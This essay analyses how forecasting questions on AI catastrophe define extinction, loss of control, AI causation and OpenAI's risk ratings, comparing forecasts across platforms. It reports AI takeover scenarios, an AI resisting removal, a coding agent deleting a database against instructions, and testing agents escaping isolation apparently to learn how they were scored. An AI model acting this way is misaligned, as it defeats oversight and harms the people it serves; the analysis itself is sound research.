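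The million-year condition excludes any collapse from which humanity recovers sooner, even after a hundred thousand years. Some sceptics thought it possible that AI would bring down civilisation and that people would then rebuild it. For them, this condition alone would change the answer from yes to no. The condition also can't be checked within any useful time, so someone in 2101 would have to judge whether the collapse was permanent, as with the tyranny.

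### How the gap changes with the definition

The concerned participants' median fell from 25% at the start to 20% two months later, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups' final answers still didn't overlap, as the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4% and the highest among the sceptics was 2%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

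The organisers also asked both camps about other outcomes. The broadest category included extinction, a fall of more than half in the human population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, each caused by AI.

| Outcome due to AI | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 points |
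| Any of the broader set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the broader set within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The camps are closer in the second row by ratio, which falls from 167 to 32, but further apart by difference, which grows from 20 percentage points to 31. Someone deciding whether the risk is worth any attention may care more about the ratio, because the sceptics' estimate rose from about one in 800 to one in 100. Someone calculating expected deaths would look at the difference.

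Each camp's two medians also suggest how likely it thinks a mass killing would be to end in existential catastrophe. If almost every existential catastrophe involved a mass killing, the concerned camp's figures would imply a chance of about 60% (20 ÷ 32), and the sceptics' figures about 12% (0.12 ÷ 1). These estimates are rough, because a ratio of medians isn't any one person's opinion, but the sceptics' lower figure fits their argument that people in remote places would be hard to kill. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the camps also disagree widely about the mass killing itself, not only about whether a few people would survive it.

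The two groups appear to agree most in the last row of the table, but that row changes both the outcome and the time horizon. Broadening the outcome while keeping the date at 2100 reduces the ratio between their estimates from 167 to under 5 and leaves a difference of 27 percentage points. Most of that difference disappears only when the horizon extends to a thousand years. The concerned participants put nearly all their probability before 2100, with medians of 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the period, while the sceptics' medians were 12% and 20%. The groups therefore agree fairly well on whether AI will ever do something terrible but not on when. The timing matters for policy because policymakers can do much more about the next few decades than about later centuries.

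The camps differed most on extinction. The median probability that AI systems would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned camp and 0.02% among the sceptics. But the sceptics gave a higher probability to one outcome, a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI (4%, against 2% in the concerned camp).

### Powerful AI and displacement

The sceptics also expected AI to become very capable. Their median probability that it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned camp's 88%. But they argued that the remaining tasks might be important, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy such systems widely.

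Participants' answers to a separate question about power showed how much weight they gave these obstacles. They named the year, if any, by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

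This question comes closest to measuring disempowerment, the loss of humanity's power over its own future, but it also covers outcomes that people might welcome. For example, people might hand decisions to AI advisers they trust, and some participants said that displacement need not be bad. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its wording may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. A February 2026 survey asked about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and the median answer was 25% among the 59 respondents who let the organisers publish their answers. Because the question combined the two outcomes, the answers don't show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was.

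### Looking for evidence that would settle the dispute

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", possible events, mostly by 2030, that might change people's estimates. The organisers turned the best into 33 quick questions and four longer ones. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would estimate the risk by 2100 to be if it happened.

The crux that would most reduce the typical disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In the organisers' example, two participants started 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would bring them only about one point closer on average.

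Most of that small effect comes from the case in which METR finds no such abilities, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR did find them, but considered this very unlikely. Another crux was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Resolving it would probably drive the camps further apart. It mattered greatly to the concerned camp, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it wouldn't affect them at all.

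Rosenberg and colleagues are cautious about these conditional forecasts. When concerned participants spent an hour instead of ten minutes on a question about increasingly deadly AI accidents, their median answer changed from treating such accidents as a bad sign to treating them as a good sign. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that sceptics and concerned participants differed in ways that had little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fate of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

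### A takeover that leaves people alive

After the institute published the report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to its main definition. He estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He thought that, by default, the economy would grow enormously after a takeover and whoever was in power would keep some humans alive.

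Greenblatt gave several examples in which humanity loses control of its future but output stays far above $1 trillion and the population far above 1 million. AI systems might seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, and leave the survivors a tiny share of a vast economy. They might form an alliance with a powerful country and gradually come to dominate it, without having a reason to kill large numbers of people. Or they might win legal rights, compete peacefully and eventually own most of the world's resources. He admitted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions are, since everyone now alive could still live a full life.

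The objection matters for anyone reading the 20% figure as the chance that AI will ruin humanity's future. A forecaster who shared Greenblatt's view and put the chance of an existential takeover at 40% would have to report only about 10%. Multiplying the concerned camp's median by four would be wrong, though, because Greenblatt's "quarter" is one person's estimate. The camp's answer of 32% for mass death suggests that many members expected a takeover to be far deadlier than he did.

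The authors replied that they had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts, they couldn't find satisfactory resolution criteria for either. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger.

Greenblatt suggested testing for takeover by asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He would also require that nobody had intended these systems as successors, or that their aims had turned out to be seriously different from those their makers wanted. This would exclude a deliberate and successful handover. But the test depends on what the systems could do, so a panel would have to judge it without an event to point to. Greenblatt regretted that the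 wording had to be so complicated.

### Seven definitions of loss of control

Policymakers more often speak of "loss of control". California's SB 53 includes it among the incidents that AI developers must report, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) find that the term has no agreed meaning. They quote the EU code, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, a RAND report on emergency preparedness, an action plan by the firm Gladstone, a bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal, and a statement by experts who met in Shanghai in 2025.

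Three cases show how far these definitions differ. In the first, a real incident, a coding system wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. In the second, a published scenario called CyberChain Reaction, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The third is Greenblatt's peaceful takeover, at a stage when nobody can reverse it.

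| Definition, shortened | Deleted database | CyberChain Reaction | Peaceful takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | yes, if read literally | yes | yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: AI disobeys instructions, exceeds its intended scope or pursues unintended goals, among other things | yes | yes | probably |
| RAND: oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | no | yes | unclear |
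| International AI Safety Report: AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | no | yes | yes |
| Singapore Consensus: much the same, but for advanced AI | no | unclear | yes |
| Shanghai statement: AI operates outside anyone's control and poses catastrophic and existential risks | no | unclear | yes |
| Gladstone: AI becomes so capable that it escapes all efforts to contain its impact | no | no | probably |

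The first two answers for the EU code and for the International AI Safety Report follow Stix and colleagues, and the rest follow the wording of each definition. CyberChain Reaction does not meet Gladstone's definition because people eventually contain the system. Whether it counts under the Shanghai statement is unclear because a disaster on that scale may be catastrophic without threatening humanity's existence. Whether the peaceful takeover counts under RAND's definition is also unclear because people may have deliberately granted the AI systems their rights.

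A question on whether loss of control will occur by 2030 would already have resolved yes under a literal reading of the EU code. Stix and colleagues mention an even smaller incident that would be enough. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing AI agent, bought something when its user had only told it to find the cheapest option. They argue that the code's drafters can't have meant such cases, since a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. Their reading is reasonable, but a forecaster can't assume that whoever resolves the question will share it.

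The paper's own proposal sorts events by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. "Deviation" covers harm that is limited and easy to contain, like the deleted database. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The paper places the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance. Its review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Eight of those were bounded and four were strict.

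The dollar boundary makes the categories easier to apply, but the chart uses the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so it can't distinguish a costly accident that ends in a day from an equally costly one that nobody can stop. Damage is also a poor measure of control. Greenblatt's peaceful takeover might cause no economic loss at all and so rank below the deleted database. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

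They also warn that control may be lost so gradually that nobody can identify the moment it happened. In the peaceful takeover, that moment could be the year AI systems gained legal rights or the year, perhaps decades later, they came to own most of the world's capital. A question with a 2050 deadline could resolve either way, depending on which event its writer chose to count as the loss of control.

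## When harm counts as caused by AI

Most harm that involves AI has other causes too. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse gives it without checking, and the patient dies. Either a correct recommendation or a check by the nurse would have prevented the death. The resolution criteria for a question about AI harm therefore need a causal test, which determines when harm counts as caused by AI. Question writers use several different tests, and the hospital death would pass some and fail others.

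### "But for" the involvement of AI

Forecasters in the XPT estimated the chance of extinction "due to AI". *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the tournament's definition, which requires AI to be "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths". It covers events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before. The same definition was used in the *Conditional Trees* study, which turned interviews with 24 people into 75 questions about early signs of danger. Metaculus has a similar question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* by lbiii (2024). Its 76 forecasters put the chance at 2% in October 2025.

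Applying the test means imagining the same year without AI's involvement and judging whether the event would still have happened. The hospital patient would probably have lived, so that death counts as caused by AI. The nurses' carelessness would also count as a cause under the same test, because an event can have many "but for" causes.

The phrase "extremely unlikely" could exclude some harm that AI causes. If a false alarm from an AI system starts a war that had a 10% chance of starting that year anyway, most people would say that AI caused the war. But a 10% chance isn't extremely unlikely, so a strict reader could decide that the war doesn't count.

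The one-year limit excludes remote influences. Without it, almost anything that happens in 2090 might count, since AI will probably have affected everything by then. But the limit also excludes some cases that a question writer would want to count. If a group uses AI to design a virus and stores it for 18 months before releasing it, AI's involvement may fall outside the window. Slow damage is even harder to capture. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one. If a decade of AI-driven fraud and propaganda weakened governments until an ordinary crisis brought them down, most of AI's contribution would come before the final year.

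### Malfunction

The two Metaculus questions on events "precipitated by AI malfunction" use a much narrower test. The event must involve "an AI system behaving unexpectedly". A disaster doesn't count if a human ordered the AI system to cause it, or if the cause was human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system properly.

The negligence rule could exclude nearly every serious accident, because investigators can usually find somebody who ignored a warning or skipped a check, as the nurse did. Forecasters probably don't read the rule that strictly, since by November 2025 they were putting an 80% probability on the question with the lower threshold.

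Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* a million deaths has a similar test. The AI's actions must be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators", and incidents in which operators knew the risks but ignored them don't count. Research that documents a danger therefore makes it harder for a disaster of that kind to qualify, because the danger becomes more predictable.

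Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* excludes human misuse and any system that "was operating as designed (even if harmful)". A company that sells self-driving cars with a known, low crash rate could argue that the cars were operating as designed even in fatal crashes. Whoever resolves the question might accept that argument and exclude the crashes, even though a jury might not accept it.

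### Fault

The Manifold copy of Nicholas Carlini's question requires the AI system to be "the primary cause of the deaths or damage". He suggests judging this by asking who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI system designs a bridge that no human reviews, and the bridge collapses, the deaths count. If an engineer who knows that the system makes mistakes reviews and approves the design, the engineer is at fault.

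Carlini's example of self-driving cars shows that he means the legal version loosely. A death counts if the car was at fault rather than, say, another driver. A literal reading would exclude everything, since courts hold people and companies liable rather than software. The bridge example becomes harder to apply as people hand more work to AI. An engineer who signs a hundred AI designs a day can't have studied them all, and it isn't clear whether a glance counts as a review.

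Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* uses a softer test, which requires the "use or misuse" of AI to be "a primary cause" but not the only one. Humans can share the blame, unless the official or news report used to resolve the question attributes the deaths entirely to human error. But AI must be part of the operational chain of events, for example by controlling a vehicle or advising that it is safe to proceed. A chatbot that helped someone make a pathogen might not qualify, even though the wording includes misuse.

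### Direct consequence

In the billion-dollar question on Manifold, an incident counts only if it is "a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output" and would not have happened without AI. Ordinary software bugs don't count, and neither do errors by simple, narrow models such as those that recognise speech.

Unlike in the malfunction questions, an incident can count here even if a human ordered it. In February 2025 the question's creator explained that a disaster counts if a human tells an AI system to cause it but leaves the planning and control to the system. If the AI was only a research assistant, the disaster doesn't count. A terrorist with the same aim could therefore cause a disaster that counts in 2028 but wouldn't have in 2025, because AI agents had become able to do more of the work. For deepfake campaigns in which the AI is more than a tool but doesn't lead the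 operation, the creator plans to cancel the question rather than answer yes or no.

One of the creator's examples also changes what "without AI" means. A mistaken strike by AI-led military hardware counts only if it wouldn't have happened under manual control, so the comparison is with a human doing the same job. The XPT's test instead compares the event with a year in which AI played no part. This choice can reverse the answer for self-driving cars, because the victim of a fatal crash would have lived if the AI car hadn't been there, but more people might have died if humans had driven all the AI cars.

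### Any use, and wide attribution

Under the broadest tests, harm counts as caused by AI if AI played any important role in it. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered attacks that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "in some important way". It resolved "no" at the end of 2024.

Other questions depend on what people say caused an event. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) required that people "widely" attribute the disaster to an AI cyberattack. It also resolved no, in January 2025. One draft question in McCaslin and colleagues' set counts a nuclear incident if an official of the country concerned states that an AI system caused it. Such tests spare the resolver an investigation, but they can miss harm that AI caused, since attackers may hide their use of it.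 They can also count harm that AI didn't cause, since a government may prefer to blame software for its own mistake.

### LEAP's wording

The Forecasting Research Institute uses three causal phrases for LEAP's two questions in its summary of the May and June 2026 survey. It calls the smaller harm event "AI-driven", and describes the death of more than 10% of humanity as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. A war over access to AI chips would be AI-related, but AI wouldn't directly cause it. The full question text is on LEAP's website, so the panel may have had a more precise rule than the summary gives.

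Judging by their reasons, the forecasters seem to have read the harm-event question broadly. They most often mentioned infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, then autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, then transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Metaculus would not count deliberate use, or any cyberattack that a human ordered, as a malfunction. LEAP's probability for a harm event and Metaculus' probability for a malfunction would therefore be forecasts of different things even if their thresholds were the same.

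### Six cases under five tests

The table applies the tests to six cases and ignores the size of the harm.

| Case | "But for" AI | Malfunction | Fault (Carlini) | Direct consequence | Any important use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses a chatbot to make a pathogen | yes, if they would have failed without it | no | no, the person is at fault | no, if the chatbot only assisted | yes |
| A year of self-driving car deaths | yes for each crash, perhaps not for the total | doubtful, if the crash rate was known | yes, where the car was at fault | yes for each crash | yes |
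| An error in a power grid's AI controller | yes | yes, unless staff were negligent | yes, unless a human approved the action | yes, if the controller is advanced enough | yes |
| An autonomous weapon hits the wrong target | yes, unless the strike would have gone wrong anyway | yes, unless its operators were negligent | unclear, the commander may be at fault | yes, if manual control would have avoided it | yes |
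| Share prices fall after a model release | yes, read literally | no | no | no | unclear |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | yes | yes, unless poor isolation was negligence | unclear, OpenAI may be at fault | yes | yes |

The grid error comes closest to a yes in every column, so the choice of test matters less for that kind of event, which is also the kind LEAP's forecasters mentioned most often. The pathogen gets a no in two columns whatever the details, and its answers in the other two depend on how much the chatbot did. Someone who mainly fears bioterrorism should give a malfunction question a low probability, however worried they are.

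The "but for" test isn't enough by itself. The share-price fall passes it, because the fall wouldn't have happened without the new model, even though the model may have worked perfectly. This problem doesn't arise in the XPT's question, where the outcome is extinction, but a question about money that used the same test would have to exclude market losses separately.

The last case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. It concluded that the main aim of the attack was probably to find out how the test was scored.

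Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they carried out the attack themselves, so it fits the direct-consequence test well. It fits the malfunction test less clearly, because someone could argue that a company testing hacking agents should have isolated them better. Under Carlini's test, the resolver would have to decide whether the agents or the company running them was at fault. The incident killed nobody, so it meets no death threshold, not even LEAP's 50. A forecaster who tracks only resolved questions would therefore miss it, though the break-in is evidence about how well companies can contain such agents.

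### When the test outweighs the threshold

A higher threshold should mean a lower probability, but only if the rest of the question stays the same. These are forecasts from Manifold, where traders' bets set the probability:

| Threshold and deadline | Causal test | Chance | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million in damage, in 2026 | AI escapes control; misuse excluded | 25% | May 2026 |
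| $1 billion in damage, with each death counted as $10 million, by the end of 2026 | direct consequence of AI; some human-ordered attacks count | 34% | July 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | use or misuse of AI as a primary cause | 73% | February 2026 |
| 1 million deaths before 2030 | AI acts in ways its operators couldn't reasonably predict | 3% | undated |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 | directly attributable to AI; misuse included | 32% | early 2025 |

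The last two rows have the same death threshold and deadline, but one forecast is about ten times the other. Another Manifold question from early 2025 was whether an AI disaster would kill 100,000 people before 2029, counting only disasters in which the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. Traders considered this less likely than the event forecast at 32%, although it required only a tenth as many deaths.

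Neither comparison isolates the effect of the causal test. The 32% question could also resolve yes through financial damage alone, and in the second comparison it had an extra year to do so. The financial criterion may well explain more of the gap than counting misuse does. There were also few traders, with eight on the 3% question.

The causal test could produce such a reversal even if monetary damage played no part. Let *P* be the probability of an AI disaster of any kind that kills at least 100,000 people, *r* the share of those disasters that would kill a million or more, and *s* the share that are malfunctions. The broad question with the million-death threshold then has probability *rP*, and the narrow question with the 100,000-death threshold has probability *sP*. The broad question is more likely to resolve yes whenever *r* is greater than *s*. If half of such disasters would kill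 at least a million people but only a fifth are malfunctions, it is two and a half times as likely to resolve yes, despite its higher threshold.

The first two rows of prices show a milder effect. In July 2025, traders gave a billion-dollar incident a 15% chance by the end of 2025 and 34% by the end of 2026. Those prices imply about a 22% chance for 2026 if 2025 passed without one (19 ÷ 85). The loss-of-control question requires only a tenth of the damage, yet its price in May 2026 was only slightly higher, at 25%. Its stricter causal test probably offset most of the effect of the lower damage threshold, though the forecasts were made ten months apart and news in between may also have affected the price.

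Metaculus's forecast for the malfunction question with the 1,000-death threshold rose from 25% in December 2024, according to an archived copy, to 40% in November 2025. Manifold's traders gave a much higher probability, 73%, to 1,000 deaths from the use or misuse of AI, even though the Metaculus question can also resolve yes through financial damage. The Manifold question has four more years to run and also covers cases that the malfunction test excludes. One of its six traders argued that AI weapons alone would probably kill more than a thousand people within ten years, and most of those deaths would come from weapons hitting their intended targets. The question's creator has also said that deaths from self-driving cars can accumulate toward the total.

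### Can anyone separate AI's share?

LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether a causal test can work for the largest disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Among experts, the median result was about two-thirds under rapid AI progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

Forecasters who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks.

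Some of the disagreement may come from forecasters using different causal tests rather than expecting different futures. Suppose a forecaster puts the total chance of catastrophe at 15%, with five points from AI systems acting alone, five from pathogens that people make without AI, and five from pathogens that people could make only with AI's help. Under a "but for" test, AI's share includes the first and third sources, which make up 10 of the 15 points, or 67%. Under a malfunction test, it includes only the first, or 33%. The forecaster expects the same events in both cases, but AI's share changes by about as much as LEAP's experts thought it would between rapid and slow progress. Pathogens also account for 67% under the "but for" test, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

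Metaculus asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs this century, will result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The forecast was 40% in early 2025, 27% that October and 25% in June 2026, when the question had 468 forecasters. Only one cause can be principal, so a disaster with several causes has to be attributed either to AI or to something else. This rule makes the shares for each cause add up to 100%, but people can still disagree about what "principally" means. In the pathogen example, the resolver would have to decide whether the chatbot or the person who released the virus mattered more.

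If every laboratory, army and power company uses AI, an any-use test will count almost every catastrophe as caused by AI, and the forecast will differ little from a forecast of catastrophe in general. A "but for" test can still exclude a war in which both sides used AI only for paperwork. But it will become harder to apply, because fewer people will be able to judge what would have happened without AI in a world that depends on it.

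LEAP's medians give some support to the forecasters who see separate risks. With rapid progress, the experts put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5 points for everything else. With slow progress, they put AI catastrophe at 2%, and AI's 30% share of the risk implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. If the median expert expected AI to become part of every danger, the remainder should be smaller with rapid progress, but it is about the same. This is only a rough check, because subtracting and dividing medians doesn't recover any one person's view.

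Comparing the total risk in the two scenarios is one way to measure AI's effect without assigning a cause to any particular disaster. The risk rises from nearly 7% to 15%, so rapid progress adds about 8 percentage points. That difference includes the risk from pathogens that need AI's help, and it would also reflect any catastrophes that AI helps prevent, which no causal test counts. But a platform couldn't resolve a question this way, because only one of the two scenarios can happen.

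## Official decisions and panel verdicts as thresholds

A question writer can ask whether somebody with authority will declare the danger significant, which avoids having to measure harm or trace its causes. The authority may be a company that assigns a risk level to its own model, a government that restricts a model, or a panel of experts that votes. An announcement resolves the question, and announcements usually have a date and a public text.

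### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI has rated the dangerous abilities of its models since December 2023. The rules it adopted in April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

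- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the levels describe what a model can do, so a model can reach the Critical level without having harmed anyone.

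OpenAI first gave a model this rating on 1 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system, both times using flaws it found itself. By late October, a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had the same rating. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra costs half as much as its predecessor and that OpenAI's example of a use for it is copying invoice details into accounting software.

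A question about whether OpenAI would report a Critical model was easy to resolve on 1 September. An outside panel applying the same definition might have found the question much harder to resolve. The evidence OpenAI described in most detail concerned one browser and one operating system, and the panel would have had to decide whether those counted as "many" critical systems. When a question resolves on OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI has to interpret the vague words, and the forecaster only has to predict its conclusion.

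Even announcements can be ambiguous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that Astra was Critical. A question closing at the end of August should probably have resolved no, but a question writer who hadn't foreseen this answer would have had to decide afterwards. OpenAI also describes its first High model in cybersecurity, from February 2026, as one it "treated as" High, which may not be the same as reporting that the model reached that level.

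### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly forecasting survey with the AI Futures Project. In the 2025 edition, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report certain risk levels by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The medians and final resolutions come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last two rows of the table come from Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025), where only one person had made a forecast.

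| OpenAI reports | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or higher in cybersecurity by the end of 2025 | 60% | yes |
| Medium or higher in model autonomy by the end of 2025 | 65% | yes |
| High or higher in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk by the end of 2025 | 30% | yes |
| High or higher in persuasion by the end of 2025 | 40% | no result, category removed |
| first High in cybersecurity | 20 April 2026 | February 2026 |
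| first Critical in cybersecurity | 23 April 2027 | 1 September 2026 |

In every row with a result, the level arrived either earlier than expected or after a forecast that left considerable doubt about whether it would. This suggests forecasters were somewhat too cautious, but the evidence is weak because all the questions concern one company, and fast progress in general would move all the answers in the same direction.

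The answer to a forecasting question can depend heavily on the resolver, as it did with the CBRN question. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework with one that had no CBRN category. The new version kept biological and chemical risks together and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research. In May, Binksmith and his co-authors therefore expected to resolve the question as ambiguous. OpenAI warned of biological risks in June and in July released ChatGPT Agent, which rated High under the company's rules, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The organisers eventually resolved the question as yes.

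That was a reasonable decision, since the question was about a model being rated High for biological weapons. But a forecaster who read the May update would have had good reason to expect no result. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after GPT-5's August release, cites a platform forecast of 65% for the same question. ChatGPT Agent already had its High rating by then, so much of the remaining 35% probably reflected doubt about whether the rating would count.

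Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the resolution decisions and had also entered forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he explains that he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. This removed the temptation to win publicly, but his own expectations could still have affected a close call.

Forecasts on questions with few forecasters can also be badly out of date. An October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025) still showed a forecast of April 2026 for the first High rating, although ChatGPT Agent had received one three months earlier. This question also had only one forecaster, who may not have returned to the page.

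### When the judge has a stake

OpenAI builds the model, chooses most of the tests and decides what the results mean. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. The group also uses what the framework calls "holistic judgment", so test scores alone don't determine its conclusions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still describes the advisory group's review and the board committee's oversight.

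Under the framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The prospect of delay gives a company a reason to decide that a model falls just short of Critical. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI to under-report for such reasons, and Epoch AI thinks this may partly explain why they gave the CBRN question too low a probability.

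Companies also have reasons to assign a level early. A high rating advertises a model's capability, and a cautious company may prefer to apply safeguards before it is sure they are necessary. OpenAI appears to have acted out of caution in biology. When it released GPT-5, a month after ChatGPT Agent, it still said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *AI and Biological Risk* puts the arrival of this ability in late 2025, some months later than OpenAI's ratings would suggest.

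OpenAI may also know more about the answer than any forecaster. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Two months after the announcement, it released a model it treated as High. The company's warning was about the best evidence an outsider could have had, but it also made forecasts after December partly forecasts of whether OpenAI would do what it had said.

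### When the scale changes

OpenAI's first framework had four levels, but the April 2025 version dropped the lower two, Low and Medium, according to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The survey's cybersecurity and autonomy questions required a rating of at least Medium, and they resolved yes because two OpenAI systems, Deep Research and o3-mini, had reached Medium before the change. If the same systems had been released in May, OpenAI could not have rated them Medium, and the questions might have had no answer.

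OpenAI removed the persuasion category because it concluded that persuasion doesn't fit its framework's definition of severe harm. As a result, the 40% forecast on the persuasion question can't be scored, even though AI's ability to persuade people is no less important than before.

The scale may soon change again. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but Astra and Terra both reached that level under the old version. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would "evolve", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. If the new version has different levels, a question about the first Critical model in another area could become impossible to resolve.

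A question writer can protect against this by copying the current definition into the resolution criteria. If OpenAI later drops the level, the question stays open, but an arbiter rather than OpenAI has to decide whether a model meets the old definition, including what "many" means.

The consequences of a rating can change even if its definition doesn't. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may, under certain conditions, reduce the safeguards it requires. Forecasters who expect a Critical rating therefore can't assume it will bring the safeguards required in 2026.

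### A government restricts a release

The LEAP expert panel estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that the directive didn't count because both models had already been released and the question concerned restrictions on release.

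The decision follows the wording, but many people who wanted to know when governments would start to intervene would consider the directive an answer. It also fits the predictions of more sceptical forecasters, who argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to new EU enforcement powers due in August and to Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model, which they took as evidence that models already had dangerous abilities.

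Anthropic's decision can also support the opposite forecast, because governments have less reason to hold back the most dangerous models if companies do so themselves. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet the company's safety standards. After a series of such decisions, the question could resolve no even though the danger was serious.

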